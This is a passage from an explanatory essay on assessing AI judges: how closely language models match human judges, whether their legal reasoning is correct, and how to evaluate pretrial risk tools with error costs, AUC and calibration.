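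The instruction about sympathy produced the best score, reducing the average gap between the model and the judges over the four versions from 21 points to 18. But the gap narrowed because the model stopped responding to precedent, not because it started responding to the defendant. An assessor who looked only at the average would have counted this as progress towards judging as human judges do.

Under the legal scholar instruction, the model also resembled the judges less than it first appears. By Posner and Saran's description, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of sympathy's effect on the judges. They nonetheless present this instruction as the only one that made the model sensitive to sympathy, as the judges were.

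### Newer models and a second case

OpenAI released this version of GPT-4o in May 2024, and it is now several generations old. Posner and Saran therefore repeated the experiment with GPT-4o at other settings and with six other models, the newest of which was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model was closer to the students than to the judges in 12 of these 14 repetitions.

Some of the newer models followed precedent more strictly than "closer to the students" suggests. A program that always followed precedent would affirm in 100% of cases in the first two rows of the table above and in none of the last two. Its average gap from the judges would be (60 + 0 + 83 + 88)/4, or about 58 points. Gemini 3 Pro's gaps were 58 and 60 points, which suggests that it followed precedent almost without exception. GPT-4o's gap was 21 points, so the newer model was a much worse judge by the standard of likeness.

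Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, run at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are. At the usual setting of 1, it was 7 points from the judges on average, and its decisions were influenced by both precedent and sympathy. At 0.7, it was 25 points away and tended to decide against precedent. A vendor can change the temperature quickly, so a court that tests a program for likeness to judges needs to keep the settings constant as well as the version.

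Some of the newer models could read the full documents. This may matter because the details about the defendant were subtle, and a summary could easily omit them. Three of the eight repetitions with full documents showed the same kind of sympathy the judges had shown, and one showed the reverse.

A single war-crimes appeal is a narrow basis for conclusions about judging, so Posner and Saran used a routine car accident case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They reused an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 US judges. A passenger sued the driver, and the judges had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps some damages, or of Nebraska, which does not. The answer depended on where the passenger sued, because Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts would here apply the law of the state where the driver and passenger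 both lived. Klerman and Spamann varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

Neither the law nor sympathy had a detectable effect on the human judges, whereas the language models mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy. A program that resembled these judges would have had to disregard the rule it was supposed to apply. The two states' rules differ in both precision and content, so the design cannot show which difference matters to a judge. It does show that the models' formalism was not limited to war crimes.

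### Written reasons and thinking like a judge

The same data are also relevant to the stricter standard of thinking like a judge. Every participant in the war-crimes experiment wrote a short paragraph of reasons, and Posner and Saran counted what the paragraphs mentioned.

| Mentioned in the reasons | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
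| Policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
| Sympathy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it was the only factor with a significant effect on their rulings. Anyone who read only those reasons would have taken the judges for formalists. Some may not have known what swayed them, and others may have known but thought it improper to write down. In either case, an assessor cannot use published judgments as a record of how judges reach their rulings.

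Developers who trained a model further on published opinions would teach it the reasons that judges give, which do not include sympathy. Posner and Saran suspect that the models are formalist for a similar reason. Most writing about courts describes judges as applying rules, and a model trained on that writing learns the official account.

Spamann and Klöhn detected the influence of sympathy only because they changed one fact and kept the others the same. An assessor can do this more easily with a program than with a human judge, who would remember the first version of the case. To check for prejudice, Volokh recommends giving the program a case twice, changing only the race or sex of a witness, and making sure that it retains nothing from the first attempt. Such experiments show which facts influence a ruling, but not the steps by which they do so.

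A program that thought exactly as these judges did would fully meet a literal standard of thinking humanly. But it would favour sympathetic defendants and then give other grounds in its opinions. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

### Which people the program should resemble

Judges disagree with one another, so "like a judge" has no single meaning. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case the magistrate chose whether to recommend a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave jail without paying first. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending cases.

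For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. Two features of the study make the magistrates' decisions look more formulaic than they may have been. Manchanda and colleagues first set aside the decisions that no good tree could predict, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a program that always refused would have matched most of their rulings.

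Manchanda and colleagues read a sample of the files for the decisions they had set aside. Every case in the sample involved an error in the records, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A program with access only to the database would miss all three.

In similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in their own earlier case 76% of the time, but the same result as another magistrate only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, so a program that faithfully copied one of them would look badly wrong to the other. An assessor therefore needs to know how often judges agree with each other before deciding whether a program's agreement rate is low. If two judges agree on 55% of similar cases, a program that matches each of them on 60% is closer to both than they are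 to each other.

Some legal questions, especially whether conduct was "reasonable", are decided by the standards of ordinary people and not of judges. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 such questions to 500 people and 26 language models, including how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one, so the comparison with the models uses only the other half's answers.

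The models' answers broadly fell within the range of the human ones, but they varied less on most questions. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, as though a flexible standard were a fixed rule. Patel and colleagues also found that the models tended to favour governments and companies:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
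| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Some of this may be recall rather than bias. US immigration law sets a removal period of 90 days, so the models may have repeated a rule that most of the human participants had never heard of. Across all questions, the models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. These differences were modest and rarely appeared on individual questions, and the study's questions did not include the facts of a case. Still, a court that used a model to stand in for the ordinary person would need to check which groups' answers the model's answers most resembled.

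### Simulating a judgment and making one

The Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, argues that even perfect likeness to human judges would not be enough. She distinguishes *prediction*, which is working out the probable result of a case, and *simulation*, which is producing the text that a judge might have written, from *exercising judgment*, which is actually considering the case and deciding it. A program could predict and simulate so well that no observer could tell it from a judge, and still not exercise judgment.

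She compares this with polls and elections. Even if election-day polls almost always matched the vote, few people would want to abolish the vote, because what matters is that the electorate decides, and a poll only predicts its decision.

The comparison shows that a procedure can matter apart from its result, but it is less clear that judging resembles voting in this respect. An election lets people choose their own government, so replacing it with a poll would take that choice away from every voter. The parties to a lawsuit do not make the decision, whether the judge is a human or an AI. A driver with a sound defence to a parking fine may care much more about getting the fine cancelled than about whether somebody exercised judgment in cancelling it.

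Bennett Moses then supposes that engineers could copy a judge's brain into software, and that the copy really exercised judgment. She still worries that people might not accept the copy as a legitimate judge. She also worries that its morals might not keep up with the community's, just as an eighteenth-century judge could learn new legal doctrine and yet fail to see women and non-white people as equals. Her third worry is that the copy would not be subject to the same law as the people it judges.

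Her third worry is that software would lack a restraint that human judges have. Judges know that the rules they lay down could one day apply to them, which discourages them from ruling arbitrarily. Software would not experience prison as a person does, and losing money would not affect its ability to provide for a family. The argument is strong for criminal sentences and for rules that affect everybody, but weaker where judges have little reason to imagine themselves in the defendant's place. Appeals and published reasons can also restrain software, but they depend on people who are subject to the law, which supports her view that people have to remain somewhere in the process.

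### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes a different objection that does not depend on experience or consciousness. The argument starts with two imaginary judges. A Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and uses physics to predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. A "syntax monster" makes the same prediction from statistical patterns in existing texts.

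The Martian and the monster both rule that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully answer only that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster only that certain words tend to follow others. Neither answer is even an attempt to justify making Tom pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that in any legal system worth having, decisions must rest on a reason of the right kind, one that could at least potentially justify them. Data-driven AI works by correlation, so it cannot meet this requirement however accurate it becomes.

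The requirement is deliberately low. Even a human judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because saying "there is a rule that says so" is an attempt at justification. The objection applies only where reasons matter. Nobody would mind if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, since a forecast needs no justification.

A program can write reasons too, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that these come after the fact. They may show that the ruling *could* be justified, but the program did not use them to reach it. To check afterwards whether each ruling really was justified, a human judge would have to decide the case afresh, which would make the program redundant.

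The war-crimes experiment is a problem for this position, because the human judges' reasons did not mention what had influenced them either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human judges also lacked proper reasons, this would discredit human judging but would not justify using AI, and that judges need only some legal or moral reason among their grounds. This is a fair answer for a judge who weighed both the precedent and the defendant's remorse. It is harder to apply to juries, since they give no reasons and their members may vote on different grounds. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes that this objection is powerful and that the argument may have to be limited to trials without a jury.

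### Volokh's replies and what remains in dispute

Volokh wrote before either of these critics, but he answers earlier versions of their objections. He responds to the claim that a machine cannot really follow rules by imagining two programs. Judge Hal applies legal rules that programmers have written into it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them by a method that nobody would call following a rule. If a panel of experts finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby. He applies the same reasoning to compassion. A machine may be incapable of it, but litigants need compassionate *judgments*, and the panel can be told to look for those.

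Volokh makes a similar reply about sincerity. People often cannot tell why they believed one witness and not another, and they find an explanation afterwards. On this account, a program that chooses the result with the most persuasive explanation, and then gives that explanation, does openly what judges do without noticing. The judges' reasons did not mention sympathy, which supports Volokh here.

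More experiments of the same kind will not settle the disagreement, because both sides are willing to assume that the outputs are identical. They disagree about what reasons are for. If reasons are meant to show that a result is justified, it makes no difference who writes them or when. But reasons that played no part in the decision are inadequate if their purpose is to ensure that the state acts against people only on grounds it can defend.

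There is also a factual question about what counts as a basis for a ruling. When Posner and Saran changed the precedent, GPT-4o's rate of affirming fell from 98% to 76%, so the content of the precedent influenced its rulings. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would call this another correlation. But a person's brain can also be described physically without reference to rules, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not conclude that people cannot follow rules. The reply is that human reasoning cannot be reduced to brain activity, whereas a program's reasoning is only its calculations. The argument then depends on whether this difference exists, which philosophers have not settled.

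On legitimacy, Volokh concedes that public refusal to accept AI judges may be reason enough not to have them, even if that refusal is irrational. He expects attitudes to change with familiarity, and notes that American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. Posner and Saran are more cautious and argue in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them entirely. In *Judge AI*, they can imagine letting AI resolve some low-stakes disputes by mechanical rules, as long as human judges review the results.

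### How the test goes wrong

A high agreement rate does not show which cases the program and the judges disagree about. The parking program matched the judges in 950 of 1,000 appeals. The 50 mismatches might be scattered at random, or 40 of them might be among the 60 appeals by drivers with a disabled person's badge. In the second case, the program would differ from the judges in two thirds of those drivers' appeals, and the overall agreement rate would still be 95%. Similarly, GPT-4o's average gap from the judges in the war-crimes experiment was 21 points, mostly because of a gap of 60 points in one version of the case. The gaps in the other versions were 3, 4 and 16 points.

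Comparing overall rates is even riskier. A program and a judge could each uphold 80 of the same 100 fines but disagree about 40 drivers, if the 20 fines that one cancelled were all upheld by the other. An assessor should ask a vendor for the individual rulings, sorted by type of case, and for the score that a trivial program would get, such as one that always refuses.

A program also scores higher on this test if it copies the judges' mistakes. In the war-crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges chose to reverse the conviction and then wrote reasons for affirming it, probably because they had only an hour. Spamann and Klöhn corrected these answers before analysing them. A court that trains or tests a program on its own old files will rarely have anyone to correct such mistakes, so the program will score lower whenever it avoids one.

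Volokh's blind panel reduces this problem, since a program can depart from the judges and still persuade the panel. The panel would still miss a mistake that its members share. Retired judges from the parking court, who never applied the ten-minute grace period themselves, would find nothing wrong with an opinion that overlooked it, and might be puzzled by one that applied it. The court could recruit panel members from elsewhere or give each of them a copy of the bylaw. But once they check the opinions against the bylaw, they are testing whether the program applies the law correctly, rather than whether it resembles a judge.

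## Testing an AI judge by the correctness of its legal reasoning

Under the "thinking rationally" definition, an assessor checks whether a ruling follows from the law and the facts. The parking program fails this check each time it upholds a fine for a seven-minute overstay, even if every judge in the city would have done the same. The assessor therefore needs correct answers derived from the law rather than from past rulings. In the 1980s, some programmers tried to produce such answers by writing the law as logic.

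### A statute as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated much of a 1981 statute on British citizenship into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, counts it among the first and best-known projects of its kind. Section 1(1) of the Act covers citizenship by birth. Written as a conditional, it says that a person is a British citizen if:

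- the person's birth took place in the United Kingdom,
- the date of birth was 1 January 1983 or later, and
- on that date, at least one parent was a British citizen or had settled in the country.

The program works backwards from the conclusion. It finds a rule that would establish the conclusion, then checks each condition by applying other rules or by asking the user. Sergot and colleagues used it to find out whether a boy called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984:

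1. The user enters Peter's place and date of birth, the United Kingdom and 3 May 1983. Both satisfy section 1(1).
2. The user names Peter's father as William, born in the United Kingdom in 1952.
3. Another section gave citizenship on 1 January 1983 to people who, just before then, were citizens of the "United Kingdom and Colonies" with a right to live in the country. The user confirms that William was one of them.
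4. Peter therefore had a parent who qualified, so he became a citizen at birth.
5. The user confirms that Peter is alive and has neither renounced his citizenship nor lost it. The program concludes that he is a British citizen under section 1(1).

The user can ask at any point why the program needs a fact or how it reached a conclusion. The program then displays the rules it is using, so an assessor can check every step.

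Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The version that ran had about 150 of an estimated 500 rules because the computer had too little memory for the rest. The work also exposed a gap in the Act. An abandoned newborn whose parents are unknown counts as a citizen, but the Act has no provision for cases where the parents are later identified and neither qualifies.

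Sergot and colleagues tried the program on only a few real and invented people, and they say they did not attempt the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. They chose this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and, in 1983, had no case law.

However, a program can make valid deductions from rules that mistranslate the statute. The Act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent unless somebody shows otherwise, but Prolog normally treats anything it cannot prove as false. Under a direct translation, the program could not prove that unknown parents qualified, so it refused the newborn citizenship, the opposite of the Act's intended result. Sergot and colleagues rewrote that rule, and they had to revise the rules for section 1 repeatedly because later sections changed who counts as a parent. In their view, such a translation can only be developed by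 trial and error and cannot be rigorously proved correct. An assessor who tests hand-written legal software therefore needs a lawyer to compare its rules with the whole statute, as well as a programmer to check its deductions.

### Open texture

The Act also uses phrases it does not define, such as "good character". The program assumes that these conditions hold and gives a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The qualification makes the assumption clear, but somebody else must still decide whether Peter is of good character, which is the difficult part of the case.

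The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that any general rule can raise this difficulty. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Logic does not help here:

- Vehicles may not enter the park.
- A bicycle is a vehicle.
- Therefore a bicycle may not enter the park.

The argument is valid, but so is one that starts from "a bicycle is not a vehicle" and concludes that the ban doesn't apply. Someone must decide what "vehicle" covers before the rule can be applied by logic. A general word has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and no drafter can foresee them all. Hart later called this *open texture*. Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would apply to a working army truck that local people wanted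 to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, faced such a question when considering whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He consulted a language model and disclosed that he had done so. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on another point. Harvard Law School reports that Newsom thinks such models may show how ordinary people use a word, but that he would not let one decide the question before the court.

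His caution has some experimental support. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about legal wording could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Newer models may be more consistent, and an assessor can test a program's consistency by asking it the same question in several formats.

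### Whether there is a correct answer

Formalists and realists disagree about how often the law determines a result, and so about how many cases have a correct answer that an AI judge can be tested against. Ceresa Gastaldo (2024), in *The automaton-judge*, traces the formalist ideal to Montesquieu, who wanted judges to apply statutes mechanically, as in a syllogism. If judging could work like that, every case would have a correct answer and could be used in the test.

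Realists reply that judges cannot avoid making choices, because they have to give words a meaning, fill gaps, reconcile conflicting rules and choose between rival explanations of the evidence. Some realists, following Oliver Wendell Holmes, concluded that the law is simply a prediction of what courts will do. If they are right, the only possible answer key is a list of judges' rulings, and testing whether an AI judge is correct means testing whether it rules as human judges do. Jerome Frank went further and considered judges' decisions wholly unpredictable, which would make an answer key impossible.

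Hart's view lies between these positions. He held that the law settles clear cases and that judges have to use discretion in doubtful ones. Ronald Dworkin later argued that even hard cases have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the existing law. But assessors cannot include that answer in an answer key if competent lawyers disagree about what it is, so in practice they can test little more under Dworkin's view than under Hart's.

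Hart's view seems the best guide for a court buying software. The realists are persuasive about how judges behave, but that does not show that rules never have a definite meaning. The judges' neglect of the ten-minute grace period does not make the bylaw unclear.

Ceresa Gastaldo adds that machine learning does not achieve the formalist ideal, because a program trained on old rulings applies those rulings rather than the law behind them. A rule-based system like the nationality program would be the right tool for that ideal. Language models learn from statutes and textbooks as well as judgments, so nobody can tell from their design alone how well they apply the law.

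### A case with a built-in answer

*Silicon Formalism* measures this with the car accident case. The passenger's losses total $750,000, and she would receive all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law. Posner and Saran ran each of the eight versions 25 times on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the state that the design treats as correct. The human judges in the original experiment, reported in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), had 50 minutes each and chose that state 52% of the time.

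| Decision-maker | Decisions that matched the key |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' score of 50% is no better than tossing a coin, because there are only two possible answers, but part of the answer key is doubtful. Wyoming's law is a *rule*, because the place of the accident alone settles the choice. South Dakota's is a *standard*, under which the court looks for the state most closely connected with the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived. Posner and Saran are not sure that it always does, because the standard also directs courts to consider where the injury and the careless driving took place. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car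 rental and the medical treatment had all been there, which may have been a permissible judgment rather than a mistake.

The reported gaps between GPT-5 and the judges imply that the judges matched the answer key about 77% of the time under the rule and 45% under the standard. Only about 13 of the 61 judges received the rule, so this difference could be due to chance. But if many of the answers counted as errors under the standard were legitimate, GPT-5's real lead is much smaller than 48 points.

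### Questions where the model has to find the law

In the car accident case, the materials included both sides' arguments and the full text of every authority they cited. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, with 413 open-ended questions about US law. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions. Each question had a checklist, with about nine points on average. An answer counted as correct only if it met every point and every source it cited was genuine and relevant.

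Of the thirteen models, all released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. It earned 85.4% of the available marks when Drozdov and colleagues gave partial credit. The first figure is much lower because a single mistake stops an answer from being fully correct. A model that gets each of nine points right 85% of the time, independently, gets all nine right in only about 23% of its answers (0.85⁹). Claude Opus 4.8 did better than that, which suggests that its mistakes tended to occur in the same answers.

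Claude Opus 4.8's score fell to 8.7% without its search tools, so a court that tests a model with a legal database learns little about how it would perform without one. The models averaged 20.4% on questions that required reconciling multiple or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% on the others. Disputes that reach a judge often involve such conflicts, so a benchmark average may overstate how well a model would perform in court.

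Scores have since risen. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live ranking by Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, with 55.77% (*Legal Research Bench*, 2026). That corresponds to 116 correct answers on the 208-question test set, so the score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which covered all 413 questions.

Current figures on false sources are less clear. Drozdov and colleagues found that 4.3% of runs met every point on the checklist but failed because a cited link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on legal tasks such as reviewing contracts for a company takeover, reports 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about three per hundred tasks, for OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, its top-ranked system in November 2026. Neither figure is a rate of invented cases, since a broken link can point to a real case and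 a hallucination can be a false statement about a contract. A court can estimate that rate for a particular product by looking up every citation in a sample of the product's drafts.

### Running the test

An assessor should first specify the facts and the date of the law to be applied. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap in 2019, so the answer key for the car accident case is correct only under the earlier law, which the materials described. Drozdov and colleagues include a date in any question whose answer might change.

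Lawyers who neither built the program nor decided the original cases should then write the key. They should work from the statute and binding precedents, and finish before they see the program's output, so that a fluent draft does not influence them. For each question in *Legal Research Bench*, a practising attorney wrote an answer, a list of sources and a checklist, and at least one other attorney reviewed them. This took about four hours of attorney time per question. At that rate, a key for 100 cases would take one lawyer ten working weeks, which is a serious expense for a small court.

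The assessor also has to measure how far the experts agree. The simplest figure is the share of points on which they give the same verdict, but some of that agreement is luck. *LexRubric* (2026), another legal benchmark, also uses *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The attorneys who marked a sample of answers for Drozdov and colleagues agreed on 83.4% of points, with a kappa of 0.644. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For example, if two lawyers each marked 70% of a program's answers correct at random, they would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If they actually agreed on 83%, kappa would be (0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.6. The attorneys disagreed on about one point in six even though they were applying a checklist to questions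 chosen for their objective answers. A court should expect more disagreement about its ordinary cases, and should not give much weight to a two-point difference between products.

Some disagreements between experts are slips that they will correct when they read each other's reasons, but others will remain. Suppose two lawyers write separate answer keys for 200 parking appeals and agree on 160. After discussion they agree on 20 more, and the last 20 all depend on whether a driver had a "reasonable excuse". If the assessor drops those 20, the score will cover only the easier 90% of the caseload, and the report to the court should say so. It is better to accept either result in the disputed appeals and have the lawyers mark the reasoning, using a checklist or choosing the better of two anonymous opinions. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected both kinds of expert verdict on the same legal work,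 and notes that the field has no settled standard for choosing between methods.

Rules and standards need separate scores, partly because a wrong answer under a standard may reflect a difference in judgement. A program that upholds a fine for a seven-minute overstay has broken a rule, but one that rejects a flat tyre as a reasonable excuse may only be stricter than the assessor. A combined score can also hide a complete failure. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 matched the answer key every time under South Dakota's standard and never under Wyoming's rule, but its combined score of 50% looks like guessing.

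### Sound reasoning and bad rulings

A valid argument from a false fact can produce a wrong ruling. The nationality program would have declared Peter a citizen even if the place of birth the user entered had been wrong. In the car accident case, Posner and Saran suggest that some judges chose the wrong state because they misread where the passenger lived. GPT-5 avoided such errors, but it received a previous judge's findings of fact and did not have to weigh conflicting evidence. An assessor can test legal reasoning separately from the handling of evidence by giving the program some cases with agreed facts and others as raw files. If it rules correctly in 98% of the first group and 85% of an equally difficult second group, its handling of evidence needs more attention than its legal reasoning.

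A program can also reach the correct result for reasons unrelated to the ones it gives. When the nationality program explains a conclusion, it displays the rules that produced it. A language model's opinion is just more output, and Posner said in the lecture reported by University of Chicago Law School that the reasons in it may not be what motivated the decision. Human judges are no more transparent. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) found that judges left the defendant's character out of their reasons.

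GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the driver and passenger both lived, whichever court it was assigned to. An assessor who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have concluded that it applied the legal standard correctly, even though the standard had no visible effect on its choice. An assessor can detect this problem by changing the governing law while keeping the facts the same, and checking whether the result changes when it should.

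The hardest failure to deal with is a ruling that applies the law faithfully and is still unjust. The figures in *Silicon Formalism* imply that judges followed South Dakota's standard about 65% of the time when it gave the injured passenger full compensation, but only about 26% when it led to the cap. Posner and Saran think that many judges were trying to do justice, and that the standard was vague enough for them to justify doing so. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the answer key required it.

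A formalist would prefer GPT-5's rulings because a legislature enacted the cap and can repeal it, and parties should be able to rely on it until then. A realist would answer that a judge who sees how the cap affects a particular person is sometimes right to resist it, and that such resistance helps the law develop. The test cannot settle this disagreement because it takes the law as given. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the right to a jury trial. A program that had applied the cap the year before, cutting an award from $750,000 to $250,000, would have passed the test even though the court was about to find the cap unconstitutional.

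## Testing a court system by how well it reaches a stated objective

Under the "acting rationally" definition, an assessor checks how well a system's decisions achieve an objective stated in advance. Pretrial release suits this test better than most court work because the court usually learns within months whether a released defendant returned for trial and avoided rearrest. It is harder to check whether an opinion is legally correct, which is one reason *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) centers its review of AI in judging on criminal risk scores.

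The test has five steps:

1. Name the outcome to prevent, such as a crime or a missed court date before trial.
2. Predict how likely each defendant is to cause it if released.
3. Put a price on the two possible errors, which are jailing someone who would have caused no trouble and releasing someone who goes on to cause it.
4. Work out the risk above which detention costs less than release.
5. Compare the results with what judges achieve on similar defendants.

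### The price of an error and the release threshold

Suppose detaining a defendant does 1 unit of harm, a crime after release does *h* units, and a release without a crime does none. If the defendant's risk of committing a crime is *p*, release does *p* × *h* units of harm on average. Detention therefore does less harm than release when *p* × *h* is greater than 1, or when *p* is greater than 1/*h*.

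The threshold is 0.2 when *h* = 5 and 0.5 when *h* = 2. For a defendant with a risk of 0.3, the expected loss from release is 1.5 units when *h* = 5 and 0.6 when *h* = 2, so a rational agent would detain this person in the first case and release them in the second. The points in the earlier bail example follow the same formula. Compared with a successful release, detention lost 15 points and a missed court date lost 40, so *h* was about 2.7 and the threshold was 37.5%.

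The weight matters just as much across a whole caseload. For example, among 100 defendants, 50 might have a 10% risk, 30 a 30% risk and 20 a 60% risk.

| Policy | Detained | Expected crimes | Total cost if *h* = 2 | Total cost if *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | 26 | 52 | 130 |
| Detain only at 60% | 20 | 14 | 48 | 90 |
| Detain at 30% and 60% | 50 | 5 | 60 | 75 |
| Detain everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

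Moving from the second policy to the third prevents nine crimes and jails 30 more people. The algorithm can estimate both numbers, but it cannot determine how many more people it is acceptable to jail to prevent one crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that wrongly treating someone as low-risk does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly treating someone as high-risk. These ratios compare only errors, so jailing someone who would have committed a crime counts as harmless. The expected harm of detention is then 1 − *p*, and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *h*), which is about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15. A court would therefore release a defendant with a 20% risk at the first ratio and detain the same defendant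 at the second. An assessor who receives such a ratio from a vendor also needs to ask whether it counts the harm of every detention or only of mistaken ones.

In many tools, a risk label hides a judgment about how bad a crime is compared with a detention. If a vendor calls everyone above a 25% risk "high-risk" and the court detains people with that label, somebody has in effect decided that a crime is four times as bad as a detention. The assessor can work out that ratio from the cutoff and ask whether the legislature would defend it.

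### How well deployed tools predict

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether decisions improve when judges see its output. A tool can predict fairly well and still do worse than judges, or it can predict better than judges and leave their decisions unchanged because they ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare studies of these three questions to successive phases of a drug trial. A vendor who presents only figures on prediction has therefore completed something like the early safety trials.

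The share of correct predictions is a poor measure even of prediction. If only 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that predicts "no crime" for everybody is right 95% of the time but identifies no reoffenders. Researchers mostly report the *area under the curve* (AUC) instead, which measures how well a score separates people who reoffend from people who do not, across every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. Suppose two reoffenders have scores of 40% and 20%, and three non-reoffenders have scores of 30%, 10% and 10%. Of the six possible pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, the score ranks five correctly (all except the reoffender at 20% and the non-reoffender at 30%), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and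 perfect ranking would give 1.

Court tools do only modestly better than guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the widely used Public Safety Assessment. For nine sentencing tools, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, or 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. An AUC of 0.7 means that if we pair a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the second person gets the higher risk score about three times in ten. That level of accuracy may improve averages over thousands of cases, but it offers little reassurance to an individual defendant.

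AUC also doesn't measure *calibration*, which the threshold depends on. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% go on to reoffend. If a vendor halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a defendant whose true risk was 30% would now score 15% and fall below the threshold of 20%. The assessor therefore needs to check calibration as well, but very few validation studies report it.

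The technology behind these figures is mostly old. Most deployed tools just add up weighted factors, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one court or parole system, at the Pennsylvania parole board, that uses more advanced machine learning. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether newer methods would predict better. Newer methods give the largest gains on rich data such as images or text, whereas a typical risk score uses a handful of facts.

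### Comparing an algorithm with judges in New York

To compare a program with judges fairly, an assessor has to hold the number of releases constant. In the table above, a judge who jailed 50 of the 100 defendants by drawing lots would allow 13 crimes on average, while a program that detained only the 20 riskiest would allow 14. The judge looks slightly better despite having no skill, because 30 more people are in jail. If the judge and the program each detain 20 people, the difference in crimes reflects how well they identify the riskiest defendants. A judge who picked ten people from the 60% group and ten from the 30% group would allow 17 crimes, three more than the program.

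Another obstacle is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If a program recommends releasing someone the judge detained, the records contain no outcome to score. The assessor could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and criminal record. But the judge may have jailed them because of something the records omit, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

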